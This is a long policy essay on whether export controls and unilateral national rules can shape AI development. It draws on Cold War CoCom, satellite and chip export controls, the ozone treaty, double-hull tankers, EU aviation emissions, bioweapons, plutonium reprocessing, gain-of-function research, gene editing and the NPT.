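During the Cold War, the United States and its allies kept sensitive technology from the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. It began work around 1950 and eventually had 17 members, including Japan and most of NATO. Members agreed on common lists of goods, and one member could block another's request to sell a listed item. CoCom was not based on a treaty, and each government enforced the lists through its own laws.

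CoCom's enforcement sometimes failed. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian one, used false export papers to sell the Soviet Union equipment for shaping submarine propellers. Soviet computing still stayed well behind the West's. Central planning probably explains much of that gap, so CoCom's effect is as hard to isolate as that of the chip controls. The members dissolved CoCom in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Under its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, no member can veto another's sales.

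The American satellite controls had no such agreement behind them. Congress worried that satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets while investigating failed launches. From 1999 the government treated even ordinary communications satellites and their parts as munitions. European companies could already build good satellites, and one, now called Thales Alenia Space, marketed a model as free of the restricted American parts. China could launch it on its own rockets. Foreign suppliers gained market share, and from 2014 the American government moved most commercial satellites back to the ordinary export rules.

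How much of that loss the controls caused is disputed. The size of the fall depends on whether one counts revenue or orders and whether one includes government satellites. American manufacturers also did unusually well in the late 1990s, when they were building large groups of satellites for telephone companies. Their share would probably have fallen after that boom under any export rules.

Chips are closer to the CoCom case for now, because the countries that could replace American suppliers mostly cooperate with the United States. If a foreign company could match Nvidia or ASML, the chip market would become more like the satellite market, and buyers tired of American licences would have a reason to switch.

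### Chips in exchange for safety rules

Belfield proposes using the same leverage for safety. Countries would regulate their own frontier developers, and an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would certify each country's rules. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, countries without certified rules couldn't import advanced chips. He takes the idea from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

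The agreement would grow out of existing export controls in stages. Each advanced chip would first get a unique ID and be listed in a register. Inspectors would then track who held the chips and carry out random audits, and chips made later might have built-in monitoring features. Access to chips would eventually depend on following the agency's safety rules.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the current controls depend on officials being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, detect resale through third countries, and stop banned buyers from renting computing power or combining weaker chips. The controls do not give officials any of these abilities. The November rule requires data centres to check who owns their customers, but these checks still rely largely on the data centres' own records.

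The proposal resembles Nordhaus's climate club, with chips instead of tariffs. Unlike today's controls, it gives a government a selfish reason to adopt safety rules, but only if the government believes it will get the chips. Suppose a country loses 3 units by adopting the rules and gains 10 from access to chips. Adopting them is worthwhile only if the country thinks there is more than a 30% chance that the sellers will provide the promised access. Chinese officials might reasonably doubt that they will, since Washington banned the H20 chip and then allowed it again within a few months. American officials would have doubts about the deal too, because China could adopt certified safety rules and still use the chips for its army.

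The scheme would also have the least leverage over the United States, which has the most frontier developers. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory withhold chips and chipmaking machines from the United States if its rules failed certification, but both rely on American military protection, and it is hard to imagine either trying.

### The San Francisco Declaration

The closest thing to a chip agreement so far is the San Francisco Declaration, which has little to do with safe development. The United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom signed it on 15 November 2026. All ten belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group founded in December 2025 to secure technology supply chains.

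Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) carries the full text of the Declaration. The signatories agree on the need to protect sensitive technologies, including the materials and knowledge needed to make them, and critical infrastructure, such as ports, power supplies and data networks. They call this "a shared endeavor" and promise to set up working groups. One of the five proposed groups would deal with the security and resilience of AI ("super intelligence" in the text). The Declaration is much weaker than CoCom because it contains no common list of banned goods, no veto and no penalties. It also sets no safety standard for developers.

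The ten signatories of the agreement to secure AI supply chains did not include Taiwan or the Netherlands, although they are home to TSMC and ASML. American officials expected the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission to sign the following week, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). China objected to what its foreign ministry called closed and exclusive groupings (VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026)).

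The Declaration doesn't stop the United States from acting alone, even against its partners. The rule that BIS released the next day requires new licences for many chips going to Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which had both just signed the Declaration. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns of immediate disruption for some chip designers in Israel, which had also just signed.

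### What would weaken the leverage

Belfield's proposal assumes that frontier AI will keep needing enormous amounts of computing power in a few visible places. He accepts that the proposal would be much less attractive if larger models stopped improving, if developers could spread training across many sites, or if better methods greatly reduced the number of chips needed.

More efficient training is already a problem for the controls. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the first American limits. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) presents this as part of a wider adjustment to scarce chips, which also includes models that need less computing power. If the controls encouraged these methods and developers published them, the controls also made powerful AI cheaper for everyone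 else.

Suppose training a model with some dangerous ability takes 100,000 chips, and a country under export controls can get only 10,000. If better methods halve the number needed every year, that country can train the model in a little over three years. The leading developers will have better models by then, so the controls may still preserve a military advantage. But a model that can help someone make a pathogen doesn't become less dangerous when better models exist elsewhere.

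A country can also avoid training a model from scratch. Running an open-weight model takes far fewer chips than training one, and Washington has accused Chinese companies of training their systems to imitate American ones.

Advanced lithography machines may give longer-lasting leverage than chips. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to produce its own until after 2030. The seller loses control of a chip once it reaches a Chinese data centre, and developers have typically kept using older generations of chips for frontier training for about four years.

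## When did one country's rule on a technology lead others to follow?

Chip controls work by withholding something that other countries need. A government can also regulate its own market and hope that others adopt the same rule. The United States did this with ozone-depleting sprays, oil tankers and genetic engineering, and the EU tried it with airline emissions.

These well-known cases are a biased sample. People remember a national rule when other countries follow it or fight it, and few historians write about rules that other countries ignored. The cases can suggest what helps a rule spread, but they can't show how often rules spread.

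### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, insulating foam and solvents, but spray cans accounted for about half of the world's consumption. Sweden became the first country to ban CFC sprays, in January 1978, according to EarthSky. Two months later three American agencies ordered an end to most uses of CFCs in sprays, and the phase-out began that October.

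Much of the American reduction came before the ban. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) press release *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) reports that CFC emissions from sprays had already fallen from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977. Many producers had switched to other gases or to mechanical pumps. The alternatives were also cheap. An announcement from the Consumer Product Safety Commission, one of the agencies that issued the ban, gives the EPA's estimate that the industry might lose $169 million to $267 million a year for four years, but that consumers might save $58 million to $240 million.

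Several other countries also banned CFC sprays. The European Community did less, agreeing in 1980 to cut their use by 30% and to stop adding production capacity. World demand for CFCs fell for a while, but production rose again as companies developed new uses, according to a history from the Clinton White House.

Total production later rose, and it would probably have been even higher without the ban, because demand for foams and solvents was already growing quickly. But banning one use could only delay the rise. If the other uses grew by 7% a year, they would double in about ten years, which would cancel the reduction even if every country had banned sprays.

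#### What the treaty added

The United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. They promised to cut their production and imports of certain CFCs to half of 1986 levels by 1998, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). Governments later tightened the treaty several times until it banned CFCs almost completely, and every country joined. Scientists now expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040. The treaty is the main reason, because it covered all the main uses of CFCs and all the countries that produced them.

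The American ban may have helped bring about the treaty. Chemical companies in the United States had already lost most of their spray market and faced the possibility of more domestic rules. In 1986 their main lobby group backed international limits, which would also bind its members' foreign competitors. But the discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985 also changed many minds, and would have done so without any ban on sprays.

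The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. Barrett argues that this threat was credible because production would otherwise have moved to non-members, which gave members their own reason to stop the trade. Trade threats are often not credible, because cutting off trade also hurts the country that does it. When Russia threatened not to comply, the other members hinted that they would restrict trade with it, and Barrett reports that the hint worked. The members had also threatened to restrict trade in goods made with CFCs, but never had to.

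Rich countries also paid poorer countries' compliance costs through a fund. Barrett thinks these payments made the trade threat fairer, since some countries had little interest of their own in protecting the ozone layer. But there was still a temptation to free ride, because rich countries now had to make sure that each of them paid its share.

#### The return of CFC-11

In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned chemicals, had been rising unexpectedly since around 2012. The ban had been in force since 2010, according to UNEP's *CFC-11*. Researchers used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace a large part of the increase to eastern China, where factories had been making insulating foam with the chemical. The Chinese government stepped up inspections, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen sharply.

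Scientists, not the treaty's reporting system, discovered the violation. They could do so because CFC-11 spreads through the air, where researchers in other countries can measure it, but they still took about six years to report it. The Environmental Investigation Agency (2021), a campaign group, complains that governments have to report their own violations and that the Protocol has never funded regular monitoring of the chemicals it controls.

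### Oil tankers

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled more than 11 million gallons of oil. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. The act required new tankers calling at American ports to have a double hull, with a space between the outer skin and the cargo tanks, so that a ship could hit a rock without necessarily losing oil. It barred older single-hull tankers in stages, starting in 1995.

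In November 1990 the United States proposed the same requirement to the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, according to the National Academies. The IMO adopted a version of it in March 1992. The IMO's *Construction Requirements for Oil Tankers* explains that the rule applied to tankers of 5,000 tonnes or more ordered after 6 July 1993, and that owners could use another design if the IMO approved it. Countries with over 99% of the world's merchant shipping belong to the underlying treaty, according to the American ocean agency NOAA.

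Shipowners had a good reason to accept double hulls. A tanker can last 25 years or more, and a new one with a single hull could never have served one of the world's largest oil importers. The new design was also affordable. The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) estimates that a double-hulled tanker cost 9–17% more to build and 5–13% more to run. The extra cost came to about 10 cents per barrel, or a tenth of the cost of transport. Since transport made up 5–10% of the price of delivered oil, customers would have paid at most about 1% more.

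#### Why the American law wasn't enough

The American law could have made American waters safer without reducing the risk worldwide. Suppose 100 tankers carry the world's oil, 20 of them have double hulls, and the United States needs 20 ships. Owners can send all the double-hulled ships there and use the single-hulled ones everywhere else. If every route is equally dangerous, all the risk removed from American waters moves to other coasts, so leakage is 100%. The law reduces the world's risk only if it leads owners to replace single-hulled ships with double-hulled ones sooner than they otherwise would have.

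The National Research Council points out that the American law would gradually keep single-hulled tankers out of American ports but wouldn't necessarily force owners to retire them. The international rule did require owners to retire or convert the ships at 30 years old. The IMO brought the deadlines forward after the *Erika* sank off France in 1999, and again in 2003. The switch to double hulls, prompted largely by the United States and Europe, still took the tanker industry more than 20 years, according to TradeWinds.

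Other countries followed the American lead, but the United States never fully accepted the international version. MarineLink's *Double Hull Update* reports that the US government supported that version's principles but reserved its position because of technical differences from the American law. It also reports that in 2002 the government declared later amendments would not apply to the United States without its specific approval.

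#### Fewer spills

*Oil Tanker Spill Statistics 2025*, from ITOPF, which advises shipowners on spills, reports 358 tanker spills of at least 7 tonnes in the 1990s, 181 in the 2000s and 63 in the 2010s. Spills fell even though ships carried more oil. But the decline began long before the American law, and more than half of all large spills since 1970 happened in the 1970s.

Double hulls also can't explain why American spills fell between 1991 and 1995, because no single-hull tankers were forced to retire until 1995. The National Research Council credits several other changes, including better inspections and shipowners' fear of having to pay for a spill. The Oil Pollution Act, which required double hulls, had also increased shipowners' liability, and that may have prevented some spills.

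Individual accidents provide better evidence for double hulls. In accidents that the Coast Guard investigated between 2001 and 2008, double hulls reduced the average size of a spill by an estimated 62% for tankers and 20% for barges. So the rule probably made the world's seas safer, though it accounts for only part of the decline.

Some early double-hulled ships were legal but badly designed. Ships with a single cargo tank across their width would lose about twice as much oil in an average accident as those with divided tanks. Four of the 19 designs that the National Research Council studied could also become unstable while loading or unloading. The council criticised the United States for requiring double hulls without taking the lead on technical standards for them. When other countries follow a rule, they can copy its weaknesses as well as its strengths.

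### Aviation emissions

In 2008, the EU passed a law to include airlines in its carbon market. From 2012, airlines would need allowances for flights to and from Europe, including the part over other countries. *EU Aviation between Crisis and Climate Policy* (Brazzola, 2026) names China and the United States as the main opponents. Congress authorized the transport secretary to forbid American airlines to take part, and China barred its airlines from joining without permission.

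The EU gave way before it had collected any money for these flights. It limited the charge to flights within Europe, on condition that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation agency, develop a global scheme.

ICAO agreed on a scheme called CORSIA in 2016. Airlines buy credits from climate projects in other sectors to offset their emissions above a baseline, which ICAO has set at 85% of the 2019 level. The scheme doesn't require them to reduce their own emissions.

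In a simplified example, an airline emitted 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide on its international routes in 2019 and emits 110,000 tonnes now. Under CORSIA it offsets 25,000 tonnes, which costs $400,000 at $16 a credit. If the EU carbon market covered the same flights, the airline would need allowances for all 110,000 tonnes, which would cost €8.25 million at €75 each. Both prices are within the ranges Brazzola gives for 2026.

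CORSIA also covers only about 60% of international aviation emissions, because countries such as China, India, Brazil and Russia haven't joined. Participation becomes mandatory for most countries in 2027, but Transport & Environment, a campaign group, notes that neither China nor the United States has put the scheme into national law. It also argues that most of the available credits don't represent real reductions.

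#### A weak global scheme as a shield

The EU's attempt probably made ICAO act sooner. But opponents of a stricter European charge now use CORSIA, the global scheme, to argue against one. Brazzola reports that airlines until recently considered CORSIA inadequate. Their trade bodies now want governments to strengthen it, evidently to keep international flights out of the EU's carbon market.

In July 2026 the European Commission proposed charging for departing flights of up to 5,000 kilometres from 2029. According to GreenAir News, this would include flights from Frankfurt to Istanbul and Dubai but not to the United States or China. The Commission limited the distance to avoid another backlash from those two countries, according to de Briant (2026) in *EU expands aviation carbon market as doubts grow over global emissions rules*.

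The EU plan still met opposition. ICAO (2026) warned that it would undermine the only global measure, and an American official told Reuters that the United States was "deeply concerned", although none of its flights would pay. Saudi Arabia and Qatar have also opposed the plan at ICAO, according to *Ausweitung des EU-Emissionshandels stößt bei ICAO-Versammlung auf Widerstand* (2026). Transport & Environment estimates that the proposal would cover about 21 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, while Brazzola puts the figure for all departing flights at about 80 million.

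A European rule on methane from imported oil, gas and coal ran into similar trouble in 2026. The EU agreed to delay it until January 2029, according to Arab News' *EU countries, Parliament agree to delay methane regulation by two years* (2026). The United States had pressed for a delay, but so had France, and the war with Iran had made energy supplies less secure.

#### Why tankers and not airlines?

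The EU controlled access to its airports just as the United States controlled access to its ports, so market power doesn't explain the difference. Cost probably doesn't either, since the carbon market adds only about €7 to the price of an average flight within Europe.

A better explanation is that the EU was trying to charge airlines from the United States and China, two countries that could retaliate. Many tankers sail under the flags of small countries such as Panama and Liberia, which couldn't do much to punish the United States. Americans also wanted to prevent spills in their own waters, while the EU was charging for emissions that took place partly over other countries.

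### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different species, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Some worried that they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. Scientists seem to have largely complied.

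In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the research could resume with precautions matched to the risk. For riskier experiments, researchers would use sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines bound only researchers at institutions that received NIH money, but companies generally followed them voluntarily. Britain set up its own advisory group the same year. Canada, Japan and several European countries soon had guidelines, many based on the American or British ones.

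No government had to threaten another, because scientists from many of these countries had attended the Asilomar meeting, the precautions were fairly cheap, and a laboratory that ignored them could lose its funding and reputation. But Asilomar is a weak example of a country acting alone, because scientists internationally had largely agreed on the approach before the American government adopted it.

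It is hard to say how much harm the guidelines prevented. Nobody has traced an epidemic to this research, but later experiments suggested the danger was smaller than many people had feared, and the NIH began relaxing its rules within three years. If the research was never very dangerous, there would have been no epidemic even without the guidelines. The meeting also focused on accidents and left out biological weapons, so it offers little evidence about deliberate misuse.

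### Would an AI rule spread in the same way?

Five conditions seem to have helped some of these rules spread. The table shows how well each case met them.

| Condition | CFCs | Tankers | Airlines | Recombinant DNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of a large market or port | Yes, by treaty members together | Yes | Yes, but others could retaliate | Partly, through research funding |
| Cheap substitutes | Yes for sprays, later for most uses | Yes | No, clean fuel is expensive | Yes |
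| Visible compliance | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Few producers | Yes | No | No | Yes, a small profession |
| Penalty for staying out | Trade restrictions | Loss of port access | The EU withdrew it | Loss of funding |

The conditions come from the same cases they are meant to explain, so they are untested hypotheses. They also can't be used as a simple checklist, because double hulls spread despite the large number of shipowners, and the EU had to retreat even though it had a large market and could easily count flights.

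#### Market control

AI companies want to keep selling in the EU, much as shipowners wanted to keep serving American ports. But an AI model can do harm in countries where nobody sells it, whereas a tanker has to go near a harbour to pollute it. The airline case is also a warning, because most frontier developers are American and the US government has already threatened the EU for fining Google.

#### Cheap substitutes

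Spray manufacturers could replace CFCs with another gas and sell much the same product. AI developers have no such replacement.

The double hull is a more hopeful comparison, since it made the same ship safer for a little more money. Monitoring AI agents while they work might do the same for AI. If safeguards cost 1% of revenue, the top of the estimate above for double hulls, a developer earning $30 billion a year would pay $300 million. Nobody knows whether that would buy enough safety. The comparison doesn't hold if a rule requires a company to delay a model or remove one of its abilities.

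#### Visible compliance

AI does worst on this condition because a skipped safety test leaves no physical trace for outsiders to detect. Australia learned about the Medicare breach only from OpenAI. By contrast, an inspector can look at a ship's hull, and port authorities carried out more than 40,000 ship inspections in 1994, according to the National Academies. Scientists in South Korea could detect Chinese CFC-11 in the air.

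#### Few producers

Frontier AI meets this condition well, since three companies have recently built all the most capable models. But CFC producers such as DuPont could sell the replacements, so a worldwide ban could bring them new business. An AI developer has no comparable product to sell if a government bans its most advanced model. Frontier AI will also meet the condition less well as more developers learn to build models with the same dangerous abilities.

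#### A penalty for staying out

Whether a penalty on AI developers is credible depends on who would impose it. A country that refuses to sell chips to a careless foreign developer loses some sales but reduces its own risk, so it has a reason to carry out the threat. Members of the ozone treaty had a similar reason to restrict trade with non-members, because production could otherwise have moved there. A threat by the EU to shut out an American model is less credible, because Europeans would lose a useful product and still be exposed to accidents elsewhere.

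The ozone treaty's members also offered poorer countries money for joining. The EU and California offer nothing similar to governments that copy their AI laws.

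## When did one country's restraint fail to stop a dangerous technology?

Countries that copied the American rules on spray cans and oil tankers gave up fairly little. Other countries are harder to persuade when a government renounces something they want for themselves. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, commercial plutonium in 1977 and some risky virus experiments in 2014, and many countries have banned pregnancies with gene-edited embryos. In each case somebody carried on, but the restraint would have backfired only if leakage had exceeded 100%, meaning that others increased the activity by more than the restrained countries reduced it.

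### Biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stockpiles in 1971–72 (Leitenberg, 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). It still had nuclear weapons, so the sacrifice was modest. Britain, which had already given up its own programme, proposed a treaty. The Soviet Union resisted until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States, dropping the British draft's on-site inspections and ban on research. Countries signed the resulting Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

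At the end of 1971, just before the signing of the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own biological weapons programme. The programme eventually had 40 to 50 research and production sites, some of them nominally civilian. Seven or eight factories could together have started making thousands of tons of agents within a year if a major war seemed likely. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes it as by far the largest such programme ever.

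Outsiders had some warning in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, and other governments had no right to inspect the site. Western officials learned much more in October 1989, when the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain.

American and British leaders and officials then pressed the Soviet government to end the programme as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about it but denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, and Russia agreed to open its military laboratories, but the talks on access collapsed in 1996. The three main military sites were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

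The US State Department (2025) believes that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes, and has concerns about China and Iran. Its public report gives little of the underlying evidence, and no international inspectorate can check these claims.

#### Did American restraint encourage the Soviet programme?

The Soviet biological weapons programme began in 1928, so the American decision to end its own programme didn't create it. But Soviet officials may not have believed that the Americans had stopped. After Nixon's announcement, American agencies used a double agent to feed Moscow a false story that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. They ended the operation in mid-1971.

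*Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas suggested in a 2012 book that this story may have led the Soviets to expand their anthrax programme. Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that his interviews with former Soviet officials indicated it had not influenced their decision to violate the treaty. Both could be true, since the story might have led the Soviets to make more anthrax without affecting that decision. Any such increase would have been caused by the false story rather than the restraint.

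The same problem could return. Robert F. Kennedy Jr, the American health secretary, claimed in 2025 that the government scientist Anthony Fauci had been creating bioweapons since 2001. Think Global Health's *Gain of Fiction* calls the claim false and warns that it could encourage Russia to doubt that the United States gave up its bioweapons in 1969.

#### Still no inspectors

The convention still has no inspection system. The United States rejected a draft system in 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose commercial secrets. Member governments put verification back on the agenda in 2022. CBW Events, which reports on the talks, calls verification perhaps the convention's most contentious issue of the past 25 years. In 2026, delegates broadly agreed that the 2027 review conference should set up another working group on it.

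### Plutonium

Nuclear reactors turn some of their uranium into plutonium. Reprocessing plants separate that plutonium from the used fuel so that it can fuel other reactors, but a government could also use it in a bomb. India demonstrated the danger in 1974 when it exploded a device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

President Ford announced in October 1976 that nuclear fuel reprocessing should go ahead only if the world could overcome the risk of nuclear weapons spreading to more countries (Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing*). In April 1977 President Carter deferred commercial reprocessing "indefinitely" and refused to provide federal money to complete a plant at Barnwell, South Carolina.

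Carter hoped to set an example, but France, Britain and Japan continued their reprocessing programmes, according to PBS. They did so openly, for reasons given in a declassified American memo at the National Security Archive. Most of the main industrial countries worried even more than the United States about energy security, and Britain and France saw reprocessing other countries' fuel as an important business. Several governments also thought reprocessing was a desirable step before disposing of nuclear waste.

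Some of Carter's officials correctly warned that Japan would accumulate much more plutonium than its reactors could use (National Security Archive's *Japan Announces Policy Change on Plutonium Overhang*). By 2018 Japan owned about 47 tonnes, most of it stored in Britain and France. The International Atomic Energy Agency assumes that 8 kilograms could be enough for a bomb, so this stockpile could be enough for nearly 6,000. Japan has not built one, and inspectors track the material.

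#### What Carter asked for

It may be unfair to judge Carter's policy by whether France stopped reprocessing. He told reporters he did not want to stop countries such as France and Germany from using the reprocessing plants they already had, but would urge them not to sell such plants to others (*America moves to limit nuclear fuel*).

Carter had more success in stopping sales of reprocessing plants. PBS credits American pressure with changing several governments' decisions, and France abandoned its sale of a plant to Pakistan in 1978. But Pakistan was already working on enriched uranium, another route to a bomb, and eventually built one.

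US pressure probably had more effect than the US example. The United States could veto the reprocessing of fuel it had supplied to most countries outside western Europe, according to *Plutonium, proliferation, and the price of reprocessing*. By April 1977, the administration had already replaced a "counterproductive" unilateral strategy with a more cooperative one, according to Resources for the Future's *Limiting Nuclear Proliferation*.

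SRS Watch (2024), a South Carolina campaign group, argues that the decision also benefited the United States by sparing it a vast amount of nuclear waste and stored plutonium. Keeny, in *Plutonium Reprocessing Twenty Years Experience (1977-1997)*, considers the policy clearly vindicated, though he chaired the study that had recommended it. President Reagan lifted the deferral in 1981, but no company then built a commercial plant because it didn't make financial sense. The United States might therefore have stayed out of commercial reprocessing even if Carter had done nothing.

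### Risky virus research

In some "gain-of-function" research, scientists give viruses new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals, to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic. But an altered virus could escape and cause a pandemic itself.

In October 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments that would make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through droplets among mammals (US Department of Health and Human Services). The pause didn't cover research funded privately or by foreign sources.

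The pause involved few projects. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government's infectious disease institute sent letters to at least 14 institutions about 18 grants or contracts. The institute had issued 1,008 grants in the 2013 financial year. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) ended the pause in December 2017, after the government developed a new review process. Burki reports that scientists were still split over whether the experiments were worth the risk.

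#### Did the work move abroad?

The Congressional Research Service said the pause might drive research to countries with fewer restrictions or lead researchers to leave the field, but called its actual impact "unclear". One virologist who had just finished bird flu studies told his wife that it might be time to leave academic research, according to the NZ Herald. He stayed, and opened a laboratory at Penn State University in 2017. His story shows that the pause discouraged at least one scientist, but not that his experiments moved elsewhere.

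A laboratory that wanted to avoid the pause would have needed another funder as well as another country. The NIH also funded bird flu research in the Netherlands, so moving there might not have helped. The need for other funding may have limited how many experiments moved abroad, but there is no good public count of those that did.

A better-documented weakness is how officials decided what the pause covered. An NIH committee allowed American-funded coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology to continue because it thought they didn't meet the definition of gain-of-function research. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* reports that some of the hybrid viruses later proved more harmful in mice with human genes. The group campaigns against this kind of research. Fauci denied in Congress that the experiments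 were gain-of-function. ASBMB's *Gain-of-function research* found no evidence that NIH-funded research had started the COVID-19 pandemic.

The Wuhan project began before the pause, so it wasn't leakage. The narrow definition made D in the earlier formula smaller, because the United States kept funding work that critics thought it had stopped.

President Trump went further in May 2025 with an executive order that ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight, and paused it at home until officials had written a new policy. The experiments abroad stop if a foreign laboratory can't replace the American money, but if its own government pays instead, they continue and the United States loses the right to ask for reports or set safety conditions. It's too early to tell which is more common.

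### Heritable gene editing

More than 70 countries prohibit editing the DNA of an embryo that will become a child, who can pass the changes on. The United States does so indirectly. Henry Greely, a law professor at Stanford, explains in KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies* that no federal statute prohibits editing an embryo in a laboratory. The Food and Drug Administration has authority once someone wants to place the embryo in a woman, and since 2015 Congress has barred it from considering applications to do so.

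Chinese guidelines already prohibited pregnancies from gene-edited embryos when He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced in November 2018 that he had helped create twin girls from such embryos. He said he wanted to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. Foreign regulators hadn't detected the project, and the public learned about it from a journalist and then from He himself.

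A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for illegal medical practice, and in 2021 China made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime. *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025) reports that he has since returned to gene-editing research without government support.

Companies have since begun looking for more permissive countries. Preventive, an American start-up with about $30 million, has considered the United Arab Emirates, according to Business Standard (2025). The company says it won't begin human trials until it has established that the method is safe. Katherine Long, a reporter who investigated Preventive, told KQED that she couldn't find out how it would serve American clients from abroad. Undark (2026) names two other start-ups with similar ambitions, Bootstrap Bio and Manhattan Genomics, but Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026.

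None of these companies is known to have produced a pregnancy, so their regulatory arbitrage is still in the planning stage. A related technique, which combines genetic material from two women's eggs, has already led to the birth of a boy. The New York fertility doctor who announced the birth in 2016 had transferred the embryo in Mexico to avoid American restrictions.

The bans on heritable genome editing failed if they were meant to prevent it entirely, since one scientist did it anyway. If they were meant to limit the number of children exposed to an unsafe procedure, three known births is a fairly good result for a technique that needs little more than a fertility clinic and some inexpensive laboratory supplies. Unlike the shared risk from AI that helps people make pathogens, the harm from this editing falls mainly on the children and their descendants, so a country that enforces its own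 ban protects people even if other countries don't.

### Why did nuclear weapons spread so slowly?

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine do.

Governments backed their promises of restraint with inspections and export controls. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections. In return, they would get help with peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers would work towards disarmament. Exporting countries also controlled sales of sensitive equipment.

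The treaty offered little protection to countries that stayed unarmed, and many complained about this at the time. Argentina called the treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*. Some unarmed countries, including West Germany, Japan and South Korea, were allied with the United States and could rely on its nuclear weapons to deter an attack. When South Korea secretly began planning its own bomb in the 1970s, the United States threatened to withdraw its support, and the South Koreans backed down.

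#### How much of this is due to the treaty?

CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* sets out the case for the treaty. Only North Korea has withdrawn, and no country has produced nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its safeguards. Supporters argue that inspections reduce uncertainty about what other countries are doing and make cheating riskier.

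Nuclear inspectors have missed a lot. Iraq ran a large secret weapons programme while it belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and other governments learned its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea also worked towards a bomb for years before it left the treaty.

Sceptics' more basic objection is that countries that don't want nuclear weapons are the most likely to promise not to build them. Suppose 90 countries join a treaty and none builds a bomb, while four of the ten that stay out do. Those figures would be the same whether the treaty had stopped five of its members or none.

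Researchers have tried to deal with this by comparing countries with similar rivals, wealth and technology. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* discusses 13 quantitative studies, whose results vary, and asks whether statistics can settle the question. The treaty probably helped, since it gave inspectors a right of entry and exporters a reason to refuse sales. But alliances, the cost of a bomb and lack of interest also kept the number of nuclear-armed states down, so the difference between Kennedy's forecast and the actual nine doesn't measure the treaty's effect.

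### Would AI restraint fail in the same way?

The table compares the activities that continued with two kinds of AI work.

| Activity | Easy to hide? | Value to those doing it | Outside checks | Cost of entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | Yes | Military | None | High at Soviet scale |
| Reprocessing in France, Britain and Japan | No | Energy and business | Inspectors track the plutonium | High |
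| Risky virus research | Partly | Scientific | Mostly conditions set by funders | Moderate |
| Heritable gene editing | Yes, at first | Commercial, but still small | Almost none across borders | Low |
| Training frontier AI | Partly | Commercial and military | Very few | Very high |
| Altering an open-weight model | Yes | Varies | Almost none | Low |

Plutonium reprocessing may be the most worrying comparison for frontier AI. It was expensive, easy to see and open to inspection, but governments continued because they wanted the energy and the business. AI offers more money than reprocessing ever did, as well as military power. If the United States stopped training frontier models and asked others to do the same, China could openly disagree and continue, as France did with reprocessing.

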